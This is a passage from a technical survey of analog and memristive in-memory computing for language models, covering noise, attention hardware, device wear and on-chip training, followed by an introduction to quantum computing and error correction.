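The macro's efficiency, 4.2 TOPS/W, is lower than Rubin's peak, but the macro never has to fetch a weight. Each of its multiply-accumulates takes about 0.48 picojoules. Rubin's take only 0.13 picojoules in 4-bit arithmetic, but reading a 4-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 16 picojoules, at Chen and colleagues' figure of 4 picojoules per bit. For a single user, the flash array would therefore use about 3% as much energy as Rubin on the matrix layers. Once about 45 users share each fetch, Rubin would use no more energy than the array. The comparison somewhat favors the flash array because it omits the digital circuits a complete system would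 need.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from batching, so if each token used one expert in 16, Rubin would need more than 700 users to catch up. These models also suit a stack of tiers. A dense model needs all 48 tiers for every token, which takes 17 microseconds, but if the tiers hold different experts, a token might need only two, which takes 0.7 microseconds. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) credits Büchel and colleagues with showing in 2025 that mixture-of-experts models scale better than dense ones on three-dimensional analog arrays. Performance depends heavily on where the designer puts the experts, because two that share a stack have to take turns.

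Another way to save area is to separate storage from arithmetic again, but keep both on one chip or in one package. A*STAR's *Greener crossbars for large language models* (2026) describes a design with one very dense memristor crossbar for storage and another for computing. In simulations with models including GPT-3, the design used up to 39 times less area and 18 times less energy than ordinary memristor crossbars. The weights have to move, but only a short distance.

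### How noise damages a language model

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, simulated small reasoning models on RRAM. They gave each weight a random error with a standard deviation of up to 2% of the largest weight in its 64 × 64 block. They also flipped 1% of the bits in the fractional part of each weight, to represent devices stuck in one state. Most weights are far smaller than the largest one, so a 2% error is about 7% of a typical weight if the weights in a block follow a bell curve.

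At the 2% noise level, Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, fell from 51.5% to 11.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell less, from 57.1% to 39.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 27.0% to 14.7%. Guessing among four choices would give 25%, so the model presumably often failed to give a usable answer. Wu and colleagues found this problem when they sorted its mistakes in mathematics, where more attempts ended without an answer as noise rose.

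Long solutions are fragile because the model builds on its own output. If noise causes an unrecoverable error once every 1,000 tokens on average, only 37% of 1,000-token solutions will avoid one. An image classifier produces its answer in a single run, so it never builds on an earlier wrong output.

The noise also increased energy use. In the simulation, ideal memristive hardware used 0.03 joules on the mathematics test, compared with 1.43 joules for a GPU. With 2% noise, the model gave such long, rambling answers that the memristive hardware used 2.63 joules, making it worse than the GPU on both accuracy and energy.

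Wu and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining. Letting the model reason at length before answering helped at noise levels up to 1%, but the model produced 5 to 18 times as many tokens, and at 2% it mostly repeated itself. Putting two worked examples in the prompt shortened the answers but made them slightly less accurate. Running several copies of a layer and averaging their outputs worked best. Four copies of the feed-forward layers, the large matrix layers between attention steps, brought the mathematics score back to 30.1% and cut energy to 0.22 joules. They also increased the chip's area from 75 to 193 square millimetres, which makes the capacity problem worse.

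The early layers matter most. Making four copies of only the first quarter of the layers in Qwen3 1.7B raised the model's score from 19.0% to 53.8%, compared with 74.0% without noise. The same treatment barely helped Llama 3.2 1B, whose score rose from 7.6% to 8.5%.

### Training for noise, or rotating the weights

Noise-aware training adds simulated hardware errors to a model's calculations while it trains, which favours weights whose exact values matter less. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues applied this method to two existing models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 1B, in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). Under simulated noise, both performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Their accuracy also improved when they used more computation per answer, and it did so more reliably than that of models trained only for low-precision digital arithmetic.

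This requires a long training run, on billions of tokens according to Karfakis and Gupta, who get most of the benefit without one. Their method relies on the fact that a few very large weights make an array's errors worse, because one scale factor has to fit the largest weight into the device's range of conductance. If that weight is ten times the typical one, the typical weight uses only a tenth of the range, and an error of 2% of the range is 20% of the typical weight.

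A rotation spreads the large values out. Take four weights of 8, 0, 0 and 0 that feed four different outputs. Multiplying them by a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries are all +½ or −½, with its rows at right angles, can turn them into 4, 4, 4 and 4. The largest value is now half as big. For a whole layer with weight matrix *W* and input *x*,

*Wx* = *R*ᵀ(*RW*)*x*

where *R* is the rotation and *R*ᵀ undoes it. The array stores *RW*, and digital logic applies *R*ᵀ to the result. With exact arithmetic nothing changes, but with noisy devices the errors shrink. Karfakis and Gupta rotate the inputs too, within each array, and subtract their average value beforehand. In Qwen3 1.7B, the two rotations together made the largest weights 2.9 times smaller relative to typical ones. The extra digital work was less than 1% of all operations.

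| Model | Test | No noise | Noise, no remedy | Noise with remedy | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | MATH-500 | 51.5% | 11.4% | 30.1% | four copies of feed-forward layers | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MATH-500 | 74.0% | 19.0% | 53.8% | four copies of early layers | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | several benchmarks | no figure | 36.4% | 45.5% | noise-aware training | Karfakis and Gupta |
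| Llama 3.2 1B | several benchmarks | no figure | 36.4% | 42.8% | rotation | Karfakis and Gupta |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | several benchmarks | no figure | 72.9% | 79.7% | noise-aware training | Karfakis and Gupta |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | several benchmarks | no figure | 72.9% | 78.4% | rotation | Karfakis and Gupta |
| Phi-4, 14B | four multiple-choice tests | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | rotation | Karfakis and Gupta |

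Every row reports a simulation, and the noise differs between the studies. The Phi-4 results are the most encouraging, because the unmodified model scored close to chance. Larger models generally recovered better: Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 came within 4 percentage points of their original accuracy with 6-bit and 8-bit ADCs, while Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B remained further below theirs. This is promising for large models, but the four tests in the last row ask the model to pick from a list, and Wu and colleagues found that noise does the most damage to long chains of reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested the rotation method on those.

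Another option is to leave the noisy weights unchanged and train a small correction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, the thin matrices have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original. Li (2026) stores the main weights in analog arrays and runs the corrections digitally, with an overhead of 4% per layer. Training the corrections can adapt the model to the hardware and a new task at the same time, without reprogramming the arrays. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the corrections on analog devices too. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, they had to reshape the inputs to limit noise and accumulate small changes until they were large enough for a device to register.

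### Attention needs weights that keep changing

All these methods concern weights that stay the same while the model runs, but attention has no such weights. For each token, the model computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query by the keys of all earlier tokens to get a score for each, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses the proportions to average the values. A crossbar could do both multiplications, but its devices would have to store the keys and values, and every new token adds another key and value.

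Chong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHIPSMORE*, give the size of this key-value cache:

bytes = *B* × *T* × *L* × 2 × *N* × *d* × *b*/8

Here *B* is the number of users, *T* the number of tokens stored for each user, *L* the number of layers, *N* the number of key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) in each layer, *d* the length of each vector and *b* the number of bits per entry. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with 8 such heads and vectors of length 64, so each token adds 16,384 numbers to the cache. With 16-bit entries and the model's full context of 128,000 tokens, one user's cache takes 4.2 gigabytes, more than the model's weights.

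Writing those numbers into memristive devices is slow. If each write takes ten microseconds and a thousand happen at once, storing one token takes 0.16 milliseconds, which would limit the chip to reading a prompt at about 6,000 tokens per second. Wear is a more serious limit. If the arrays hold 8,192 tokens and overwrite the oldest entry each time, a chip that read prompts continuously at 5,000 tokens per second would use up 10,000 write cycles per device in under five hours and a million in 19 days.

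Chong and colleagues therefore keep attention out of the memristive arrays. In their design, RRAM holds the fixed weights, SRAM and embedded DRAM hold the cache, and digital circuits in the network between the arrays compute attention. In simulations running Mistral 7B, the design had up to 2.38 times the throughput and 27 times the energy efficiency of an H100. The H100 dates from 2022, so the advantage over current accelerators would be smaller.

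### Attention on capacitors

Analog attention is more practical with a device that can be rewritten freely. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, use gain cells, which store a value as the voltage on a small capacitor and take 10 nanoseconds to write. A transistor turns that voltage into a current without draining the capacitor, so the stored value can be used in many multiplications. Like flash, gain cells store charge and aren't memristive.

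The design stores the keys in one set of arrays and the values in another. Currents from the first set charge capacitors, which then produce pulses whose lengths represent the scores. These pulses drive the second set directly, so the design needs no ADCs between the two steps. It also omits softmax, the usual way of turning scores into proportions, because softmax requires a sum over all tokens. The circuit instead clips each score at zero and at a maximum. It attends only to the latest 1,024 tokens and uses 4-bit inputs and 3-bit stored values.

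In circuit simulations, one attention head took 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per token. Leroux and colleagues calculate that this is 100 times faster than an H100 GPU and uses 70,000 times less energy, for attention alone. Much of the energy saving seems to come from comparing the circuit with an underused GPU. Twelve heads would use about 73 nanojoules, so the H100 must use about 5 millijoules, roughly what a 700-watt chip consumes in 7 microseconds whatever it is doing. Reading the same keys and values from high-bandwidth memory, at 16 bits per number and 4 picojoules per bit, would use about 0.1 millijoules. Compared with a GPU that other users kept busy, the saving would probably be nearer a thousandfold.

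Accuracy held up fairly well after retraining. A simulated GPT-2 with this attention mechanism averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public version and 41.5% for a software version trained from scratch under the same conditions. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the corresponding figures were 51.7%, 55.1% and 50.2%.

The cells' short memory is a bigger worry, because the stored voltage decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The simulation assumes that each token takes 0.78 microseconds, the time for attention alone in twelve layers, so the oldest key in the window has lost only about 15% of its value. A real model must also run its other layers, so each token would take longer. At 100 microseconds per token, a key would lose 63% of its value within 50 tokens. Leroux and colleagues suggest that the likely solution is gain cells with oxide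 transistors, which hold a value for seconds. Area is also a limit, because each head takes half a square millimetre. GPT-2's 144 heads would take 72 square millimetres for a window of 1,024 tokens, and the area grows in proportion to the window.

### Protecting the tokens that matter most

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about keeping keys and values in RRAM or PCM. In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, they argue that repeated writing now takes a reasonable amount of energy, and they focus on noise.

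Feng and colleagues found that noise in a few tokens causes most of the harm. Models tend to give the first token a large share of attention whatever it is, apparently because the shares have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. An error in that token's key therefore affects every later step. The most recent tokens also matter because they carry the immediate context. The team keeps the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and puts the rest in analog arrays.

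The tests covered nine models with up to 32 billion weights and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Noise raised the average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91 without protection, but only to 11.95 with it. Two small models account for most of the unprotected increase. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 15.42 to 100.78 without protection and to 17.85 with it, while Qwen3 32B rose from 6.87 to 11.20 without protection and to 7.38 with it. On a school mathematics test with noise set for a chip at 100°C, protection raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 42.7% to 80.2% and increased energy use by an estimated 3%.

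The noise model is based on measurements of hundreds of chips, so it is more realistic than simple random errors, but the language models did not run on those chips. The method also does little to reduce wear. It gathers tokens into batches to make fuller use of each write operation, but nearly every token is still written to an analog device. Leroux and Chong's objection therefore still applies to a busy server unless endurance improves a great deal.

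### The largest language model on a physical chip

Language models run on real analog hardware are far smaller than those in the simulations. In *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* (2021), Spoon, Tsai and colleagues studied how BERT, a model that reads and classifies text, could run on PCM. They combined noise-aware training with attention computed digitally at precisions down to 6 bits.

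The physical demonstration used a smaller relative of BERT. IBM's *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) reports running ALBERT with 7.1 million weights stored in 28.3 million PCM devices. ALBERT's 12 layers all use the same weights, so one set of arrays can serve every layer without being reprogrammed. An ordinary model of the same depth would have needed about 85 million weights, or about 340 million devices, nearly ten times as many as IBM's largest chip has.

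On analog hardware, ALBERT's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks was 1.8% below the software version's, with no loss on several tasks. Noise-aware fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.4% on average. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%. These results were measured, so they are stronger evidence than any of the simulated results for larger models. But ALBERT classifies text rather than generating it, so the test could not show whether errors build up over a long answer.

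ALBERT still appears to be the largest language model that anyone has run on memristive hardware. The network in IBM's *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* was larger, with 45 million weights, but it processed audio. The 2026 flash macro can hold more than three times as many weights as ALBERT has, but Narayanan and colleagues used it for an image network with 11 million weights. That network lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, a version with ten times as many categories. The largest model in Feng and colleagues' simulations has about 4,500 times as many weights as ALBERT.

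## Training neural networks on memristive hardware

Engineers have trained most of the networks that run on memristive chips on ordinary computers, then copied the weights into the devices. Training on the hardware itself is harder because it changes each weight many times, often by less than a device's smallest reliable step, and because calculating those changes takes more precision than making predictions.

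The change to a weight depends on its gradient, the rate at which the network's error rises as the weight increases. Every training example contributes to the gradient, and the contributions largely cancel. If one is +10.0 and another is −9.9, the sum is 0.1. A 1% error in each can shift that sum by about 0.2, enough to reverse its sign. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, found substantial cancellation in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Storing its weights or activations as 8-bit numbers barely affected training, but storing its gradients that way ruined it. Errors in updates also last longer than read noise, which changes with every read, because a bad update stays in the weight and affects every later step.

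### Backpropagation on a crossbar

Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, works backward from the error at the network's output. It needs three operations per layer, and Gokmen and Haensch (2020), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, describe how a crossbar can perform all of them:

1. **Forward pass, *y* = *Wx*.** This is the same multiplication as in inference.
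2. **Backward pass, *z* = *W*ᵀ*δ*.** The columns receive *δ*, the error at each output, and the rows deliver the error at each input. Take the earlier array, with 50 and 10 µS in its first row and 20 and 40 µS in its second. With +0.1 and −0.1 volts on the columns, the first row collects 50 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 4 µA and the second collects 20 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.1 = −2 µA. The same devices now multiply by the transposed matrix.
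3. **Update, *W* ← *W* − *η*(*δ* ⊗ *x*).** The outer product *δ* ⊗ *x* contains every output error multiplied by every input, and *η* is the learning rate. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the errors are 1 and −1, the products are 2 and −2 for the first row and 1 and −1 for the second.

The array can update all its devices at once. Each row carries a random train of pulses whose frequency represents the row's input, and each column carries one whose frequency represents the column's error. A single pulse is too weak to change a device, but a row pulse and a column pulse that arrive together change it by one small step. If a row is active in 40% of the time slots and a column in 50%, their pulses coincide in about 20%, so the number of steps is proportional to the product of the input and the error. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, 8,192 pulse trains can update 16.8 million weights.

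The backward pass, however, requires a second set of DACs and ADCs on the opposite sides of the array, as Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*. In their simulations of an image network on PCM, 8-bit converters were good enough for the forward pass. Using them for the backward pass as well lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, and with 6 bits the network did little better than chance.

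The parallel update is also inflexible. In *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) note that the array must apply each example's outer product separately. That rules out momentum and Adam, which adjust each update using running averages of past gradients. Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a close variant.

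### Uneven steps and the Tiki-Taka algorithm

An upward pulse followed by a downward pulse should leave a weight where it started, but in most devices the two steps differ in size. In Gokmen and Haensch's standard simulated device, the upward step is 0.001 × (1 − 1.66*w*) and the downward step is 0.001 × (1 + 1.66*w*), where *w* is the current weight. At *w* = 0.3 these come to about 0.0005 and 0.0015, so each pair of pulses lowers the weight by 0.001. The steps are equal only at *w* = 0, the device's symmetry point. In general, the update that the device makes is

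*w* ← *w* − *η* *g* *F*(*w*) − *η* |*g*| *D*(*w*)

Here *g* is one example's contribution to the gradient. *F* is the average of the downward and upward steps and *D* is half their difference, both relative to the intended step. For this device, *F* = 1 and *D* = 1.66*w*.

The last term pushes the weight toward the symmetry point whichever way the gradient points. At the best weights, *g* averages zero but |*g*| does not, so training moves the weights away from them. In Gokmen and Haensch's simulation of a network that reads handwritten digits, uneven steps raised the error rate from 2% to about 15%. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues later proved in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) that ordinary gradient descent on such devices always leaves some error.

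Gokmen and Haensch's remedy, the Tiki-Taka algorithm, splits the weights between two arrays, *W* = *γA* + *C*, where *γ* sets how much *A* counts:

- after each example: *A* ← *A* − *η*(*δ* ⊗ *x*)
- at regular intervals: *C* ← *C* + *λ*(*Au* ⊗ *u*)

The vector *u* selects one column of *A*, which the circuit reads and adds to the same column of *C* at a second learning rate, *λ*. Uneven steps still pull the values in *A* toward zero, but this mostly shrinks them without changing their sign, so *C* moves in the right direction. *C* changes rarely, so its uneven steps matter little. Once *C* reaches good weights, the gradients in *A* average out and *A* settles near zero, so the transfers become small. In the digit simulation, the error rate returned to about 2%.

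Tiki-Taka needs twice as many devices, and each device in *A* must represent zero at its symmetry point. To find that point, the circuit applies alternating up and down pulses until the conductance settles, then copies that conductance to a reference device. PCM has no usable symmetry point, because weak pulses only raise its conductance and a reset pulse erases the stored value.

Later variants relax these conditions. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* relaxes the requirement for nearly perfect reference values, and *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) estimates the symmetry points during training. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) uses several arrays per layer to compensate for devices with few conductance levels. Its tests were small enough to simulate on a single consumer graphics card in one to three hours.

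### Adding up the updates digitally

Mixed-precision training avoids most of these problems by keeping small updates out of the devices. The crossbar does the forward and backward passes, while a digital processor calculates the updates and adds them to an accumulator, *χ*, for each weight. If one pulse changes a weight by *ε* on average, the procedure is:

- *χ* ← *χ* + Δ*W*
- *p* = *χ*/*ε*, rounded toward zero
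- apply *p* pulses to the device, then *χ* ← *χ* − *pε*

Nandakumar and colleagues used PCM cells with *ε* = 0.096. If each update is 0.001, the device receives one pulse after 96 updates in the same direction, and none if the updates cancel. The circuit doesn't verify the result of each pulse, but the next forward pass uses the actual conductance, so later gradients can partly correct an inaccurate write.

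A network of 198,760 weights, trained on 397,520 physical PCM devices, classified 97.73% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.30% for software. Software did the multiplications, using conductances read from the chip. Without the accumulator, a simulation reached at most 83%. In a simulation in *Experimental Demonstration of Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, working without an accumulator required 32 PCM devices per weight.

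The accumulators need as much digital memory as a full-precision copy of the model, which is 400 gigabytes for 10^11 weights at 32 bits each. The digital processor also still computes the weight gradients, which account for about a third of the floating-point operations in training, so even crossbars that used no energy would save at most about two-thirds of the arithmetic energy.

Nandakumar and colleagues estimated a much larger saving, 22 times less energy than a digital design with 4-bit weights. The saving came from cutting activations and errors to 3 bits, which left fewer than 1% of the updates nonzero. Even then, calculating the updates took three-quarters of their design's energy. I doubt this would work for language models, because low-precision gradients did so badly in the 2026 Transformer test.

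Training also weakens the main argument for memristive arrays, which is that they avoid fetching weights from memory, because a digital chip can reuse each weight it fetches for thousands of training tokens.

### Wear over a training run

For the earlier model with 10^11 weights and 2 × 10^13 training tokens, each device could receive 2 × 10^13 updates if the array applied every token's outer product directly. If digital circuits instead add up the gradients over batches of 20 million tokens, each device receives a million updates. An accumulator reduces the number of writes further. If a device's step is ten times the typical update, the accumulator triggers a pulse after ten updates in the same direction, or after about a hundred that go up and down at random. Each device then receives 10,000 to 100,000 pulses in the whole run.

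| Method | Writes per device | Commercial RRAM (10^6 cycles) | PCM (10^9) | Ferroelectric transistor (10^10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product for every token | up to 2 × 10^13 | fails almost at once | lasts 1/20,000 of a run | lasts 1/2,000 of a run |
| One write per batch | 10^6 | 1 run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
| Digital accumulator | 10^4–10^5 | 10–100 runs | 10,000–100,000 runs | 100,000–1 million runs |

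The first row is a worst case, because many small updates would produce no coinciding pulses. But if only one token in a thousand produced a pulse, each device would still receive 2 × 10^10 pulses, more than any of the three could survive. Magnetic junctions could survive even the worst case, but they have only two states.

Endurance ratings usually count full switches from one extreme to the other, and weak pulses do less damage. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) gave four RRAM devices 1.5 million weak pulses each, with a full rewrite after every 5,000, and the devices still responded gradually. So wear need not prevent large-scale training on memristive devices if digital circuits accumulate the updates. But wear does seem to rule out the parallel analog update, which was the main attraction of training in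 the array.

### What researchers have trained

A chip from Tsinghua University combines memristors with the circuits for learning. In *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip* (2023), Zhang, Yao and colleagues used it to adapt small networks for motion control, image classification and speech recognition. Renaudineau and colleagues note that it trained only the second layer of a two-layer network, so no error had to pass backward through an array.

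A group including some of the Peking University researchers behind the RRAM equation solver has since used such circuits for second-order training. Ordinary training follows the gradient *g*, while a second-order method also uses the curvature matrix *H*, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. It updates the weights by −*ηH*⁻¹*g*, taking longer steps in directions where the error surface is flat. A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with 10^12 entries, so practical methods use smaller approximations, but even those take a lot of computation to invert digitally.

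Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *First Demonstration of Second-order Training of Deep Neural Networks*, did the inversion in RRAM while training a two-layer network to recognize handwritten letters. Second-order training needed 26% fewer passes through the data than gradient descent with momentum and 61% fewer than Adam. Adam therefore needed nearly twice as many passes as momentum, which makes it a weak baseline on this task, so the 61% reduction is little evidence of how the method would perform on language models. For a larger task, the group reports 5.88 times the throughput and 6.9 times the energy efficiency of digital processors.

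The largest models in this line of work have only been simulated. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu and colleagues simulated mixed-precision training of language models with 6.8 to 123.6 million weights, using measurements of lithium-based ECRAM. They ran Adam on the digital side, matched the converters' ranges to the signals and spread the starting weights over more of each device's range. The older mixed-precision recipe failed, with a loss of about 10.8, roughly what random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give. With all the changes, a medium-sized model reached a loss of 4.87 (perplexity 130), compared with 4.55 (perplexity 95) for digital training.

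Loss fell as *N*^−0.231 in analog training and *N*^−0.238 in digital training, where *N* is the number of weights. By the analog formula, the medium-sized analog model would need about a third more weights to match the digital model's loss. It would also need about 80% more computation, because the amount of training text grows with the model. If both formulas held up to 10^11 weights, the ratio of analog to digital loss would grow by only about 5%. This small increase is encouraging, but each formula was fitted to just five small models, each trained once. The simulation also assumed 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs without counting their energy use, so it doesn't show that analog training would save energy.

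### Learning without a backward pass

Some researchers think it is better to drop backpropagation. With a local learning rule, each layer has its own objective and needs no error signal from later layers. The chip can then train with the same one-way circuits it uses for inference, and errors in writing weights to later layers cannot corrupt the updates to earlier ones.

Renaudineau and colleagues compared backpropagation with two local learning rules on physical RRAM arrays with up to 8,064 devices. The networks classified photographs of four bear species, using 32 features that a conventional network had extracted from each photograph. Backpropagation reached 90.0% accuracy and the local rules reached 89.5% and 89.6%, a difference within the experimental uncertainty. Software training reached about 93.8%. As in the PCM experiment, the devices physically stored and changed the weights while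 software did the multiplications. A single-layer version that did its multiplications on the chip averaged 69.5%, compared with 93.3% in software.

The newer rule from Dupuis and colleagues trains the convolutional layers that extract the features. Each layer produces filtered versions of the image, called channels, and the rule assigns a group of them to each class. A group's score is the sum of the squared differences between nearby points in its channels, and training raises the correct class's score relative to the others. A uniform channel scores zero, so a strong response everywhere isn't enough for a high score.

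In simulations that replayed measurements of more than 1,000 devices of each type, the local rule classified 82.5% of house numbers correctly on PCM, using 6.4 pulses per device. Backpropagation reached 82.2% with 378 pulses per device. On RRAM, whose steps vary more, the local rule reached 84.9% and backpropagation 31.5%.

These comparisons use a weak form of backpropagation, with single unchecked pulses and no accumulator. On CIFAR-10, a test of classifying small photographs, the local rule reached 58.6% on PCM. In 2020, Nandakumar and colleagues simulated backpropagation with an accumulator on PCM and reached about 86.5%. The networks and device models differ, but a gap of 28 points is too large to ignore. The local rule has the advantage of not needing an accumulator, but it is less accurate.

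Local rules are usually criticized because none has matched backpropagation at large scale, and the memristive results of 2026 support that criticism. Dupuis and colleagues tested their local rule on networks of up to 10.5 million weights, while the largest network simulated with analog backpropagation has nearly 12 times as many. Even with exact arithmetic, their rule trailed backpropagation by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. It also fits language models poorly. It showed no consistent advantage in fully connected layers, which hold most of a language model's weights. The rule also needs at least one channel per class in every layer, and a language model has tens of thousands of tokens as classes, usually far more than the width of its layers.

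Local learning rules are more promising for small devices that adapt to their surroundings, such as a medical sensor that learns one patient's heartbeat. In the bear experiment, training took at most about 1,000 pulses per memristor. If each retraining took 1,000 pulses, memristors that survive 1.5 million pulses could be retrained daily for about four years.

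## Error correction, size and speed of quantum computers

A memristive array can run a neural network even if every multiplication is slightly wrong, because many of the errors cancel. Quantum algorithms tolerate far less error. The best machines of 2026 make about one error in every 1,000 two-qubit operations, but factoring a 2,048-bit number, a standard test case because such numbers protect encrypted data, takes billions of operations. Error correction could lower the error rate enough for such a computation, but it needs many more qubits and slows the computation.

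### Qubits, gates and measurement

Two numbers called amplitudes, *a* and *b*, describe the state of a qubit. If neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and leaves it in the state that matches the result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel each other.

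Gates change a qubit's amplitudes. The Hadamard gate takes a qubit in state 0 and gives it amplitudes of about 0.71 for both 0 and 1, so a measurement would be as random as a coin toss. A second Hadamard gate returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, whereas a second coin toss would still be random. The two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +0.5 each, which add up to 1.

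The CNOT gate acts on two qubits and flips the second if the first is 1. If both qubits start at 0, applying a Hadamard gate to the first and then a CNOT gives the pair equal amplitudes for 00 and 11 and none for 01 or 10. Measuring either qubit gives a random result, but the two results always agree. The qubits are entangled, which means that describing each one separately does not capture the state of the pair. A full description of *n* qubits therefore needs 2^*n* amplitudes, one for each string of *n* bits, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 qubits.

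A circuit on *n* qubits can compute a function for all 2^*n* inputs in superposition, but a measurement returns only one string of *n* bits, and the other amplitudes are then lost. Without further steps, the result is one random input with its output, which an ordinary computer could get by picking an input at random. The qubits therefore do not work like 2^*n* processors running in parallel.

A quantum algorithm is faster than a classical one only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and a large speedup requires a problem whose structure makes this possible. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring uses a repeating pattern in the powers of a number. Searching an unsorted list offers no such structure. Grover's algorithm searches *N* entries in about 0.79 × √*N* steps, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. Searching 10^12 entries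 therefore takes about 790,000 steps, whereas 10^12 processors working in parallel would need one.

### Circuits, ions and atoms

Superconducting qubits are electrical circuits on a chip, kept about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Microwave pulses perform a gate in tens of nanoseconds. The qubits are fixed in place and each connects to only a few neighbours, so an operation on two distant qubits requires a series of extra gates.

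Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in electric fields and operate on them with lasers. The leading example is Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios, which moves its ions between storage areas and operation zones so that any qubit can interact with any other. Scientific American's *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* gives its average error rates as 2.5 in 100,000 for single-qubit gates and 7.9 in 10,000 for two-qubit gates. Moving the ions adds further errors. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (Dasu, DeCross and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective two-qubit error at about 2 in 1,000 in tests of whole circuits.

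Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in beams of light. They too can move qubits around, and they are the easiest to make large. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists a 1,180-atom array that Atom Computing announced in 2023.

| | Superconducting | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Google Willow, 105 qubits; IBM Boston, 156 | Quantinuum Helios, 98 | Atom Computing, 1,180 |
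| Two-qubit error | about 0.18% on selected IBM Boston qubits | 0.08%, or about 0.2% in whole circuits | about 0.5% in a 2023 Harvard experiment |
| One round of error correction | about 1 microsecond | a few milliseconds | roughly a millisecond |
| Connections | three or four neighbours | any pair | any pair, by moving atoms |

The largest difference in the table is speed. A superconducting machine can complete thousands of rounds of error correction while an ion machine completes one, so ion machines need much better accuracy or connectivity to make up for their slowness.

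### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by spreading one qubit's state over several qubits and measuring only how they relate to each other.

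The simplest example turns *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ into *a*|000⟩ + *b*|111⟩, where the symbol |000⟩ means that all three qubits are 0. These are not three copies, because the qubits are entangled. Two extra qubits then measure whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree. The pair of answers is called the syndrome:

- both pairs agree: no flip
- only the first pair disagrees: the first qubit flipped
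- both pairs disagree: the second qubit flipped
- only the second pair disagrees: the third qubit flipped

The syndrome identifies the faulty qubit without revealing anything about *a* or *b*, so the machine can undo the flip and keep the superposition. The scheme fails if two qubits flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time when each flips with probability 1%.

Qubits can also have phase errors, which change the sign of *b*, so practical codes include a second kind of check to detect them. If a qubit has turned only slightly, measuring the syndrome forces it either back to the correct state or into a full flip, which the code can fix.

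The checks themselves use imperfect gates, and a larger code has more of them. Whether the larger code helps depends on the physical error rate *p*. Below a threshold *p*_th, adding qubits removes more errors than it introduces, and the logical error rate follows

*p*_L ∝ (*p*/*p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *d* is the code distance. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so it takes at least four to defeat it, and four is (7 + 1)/2. Raising *d* by two divides the logical error rate by

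Λ = *p*_th/*p*

When the physical error rate is above the threshold, Λ is less than 1 and larger codes have higher logical error rates. Just below the threshold, Λ is only slightly greater than 1, so each increase in code distance reduces the logical error rate only slightly. Reducing it a millionfold takes 20 increases in distance if Λ = 2 and six if Λ = 12.

### From Willow to Helios

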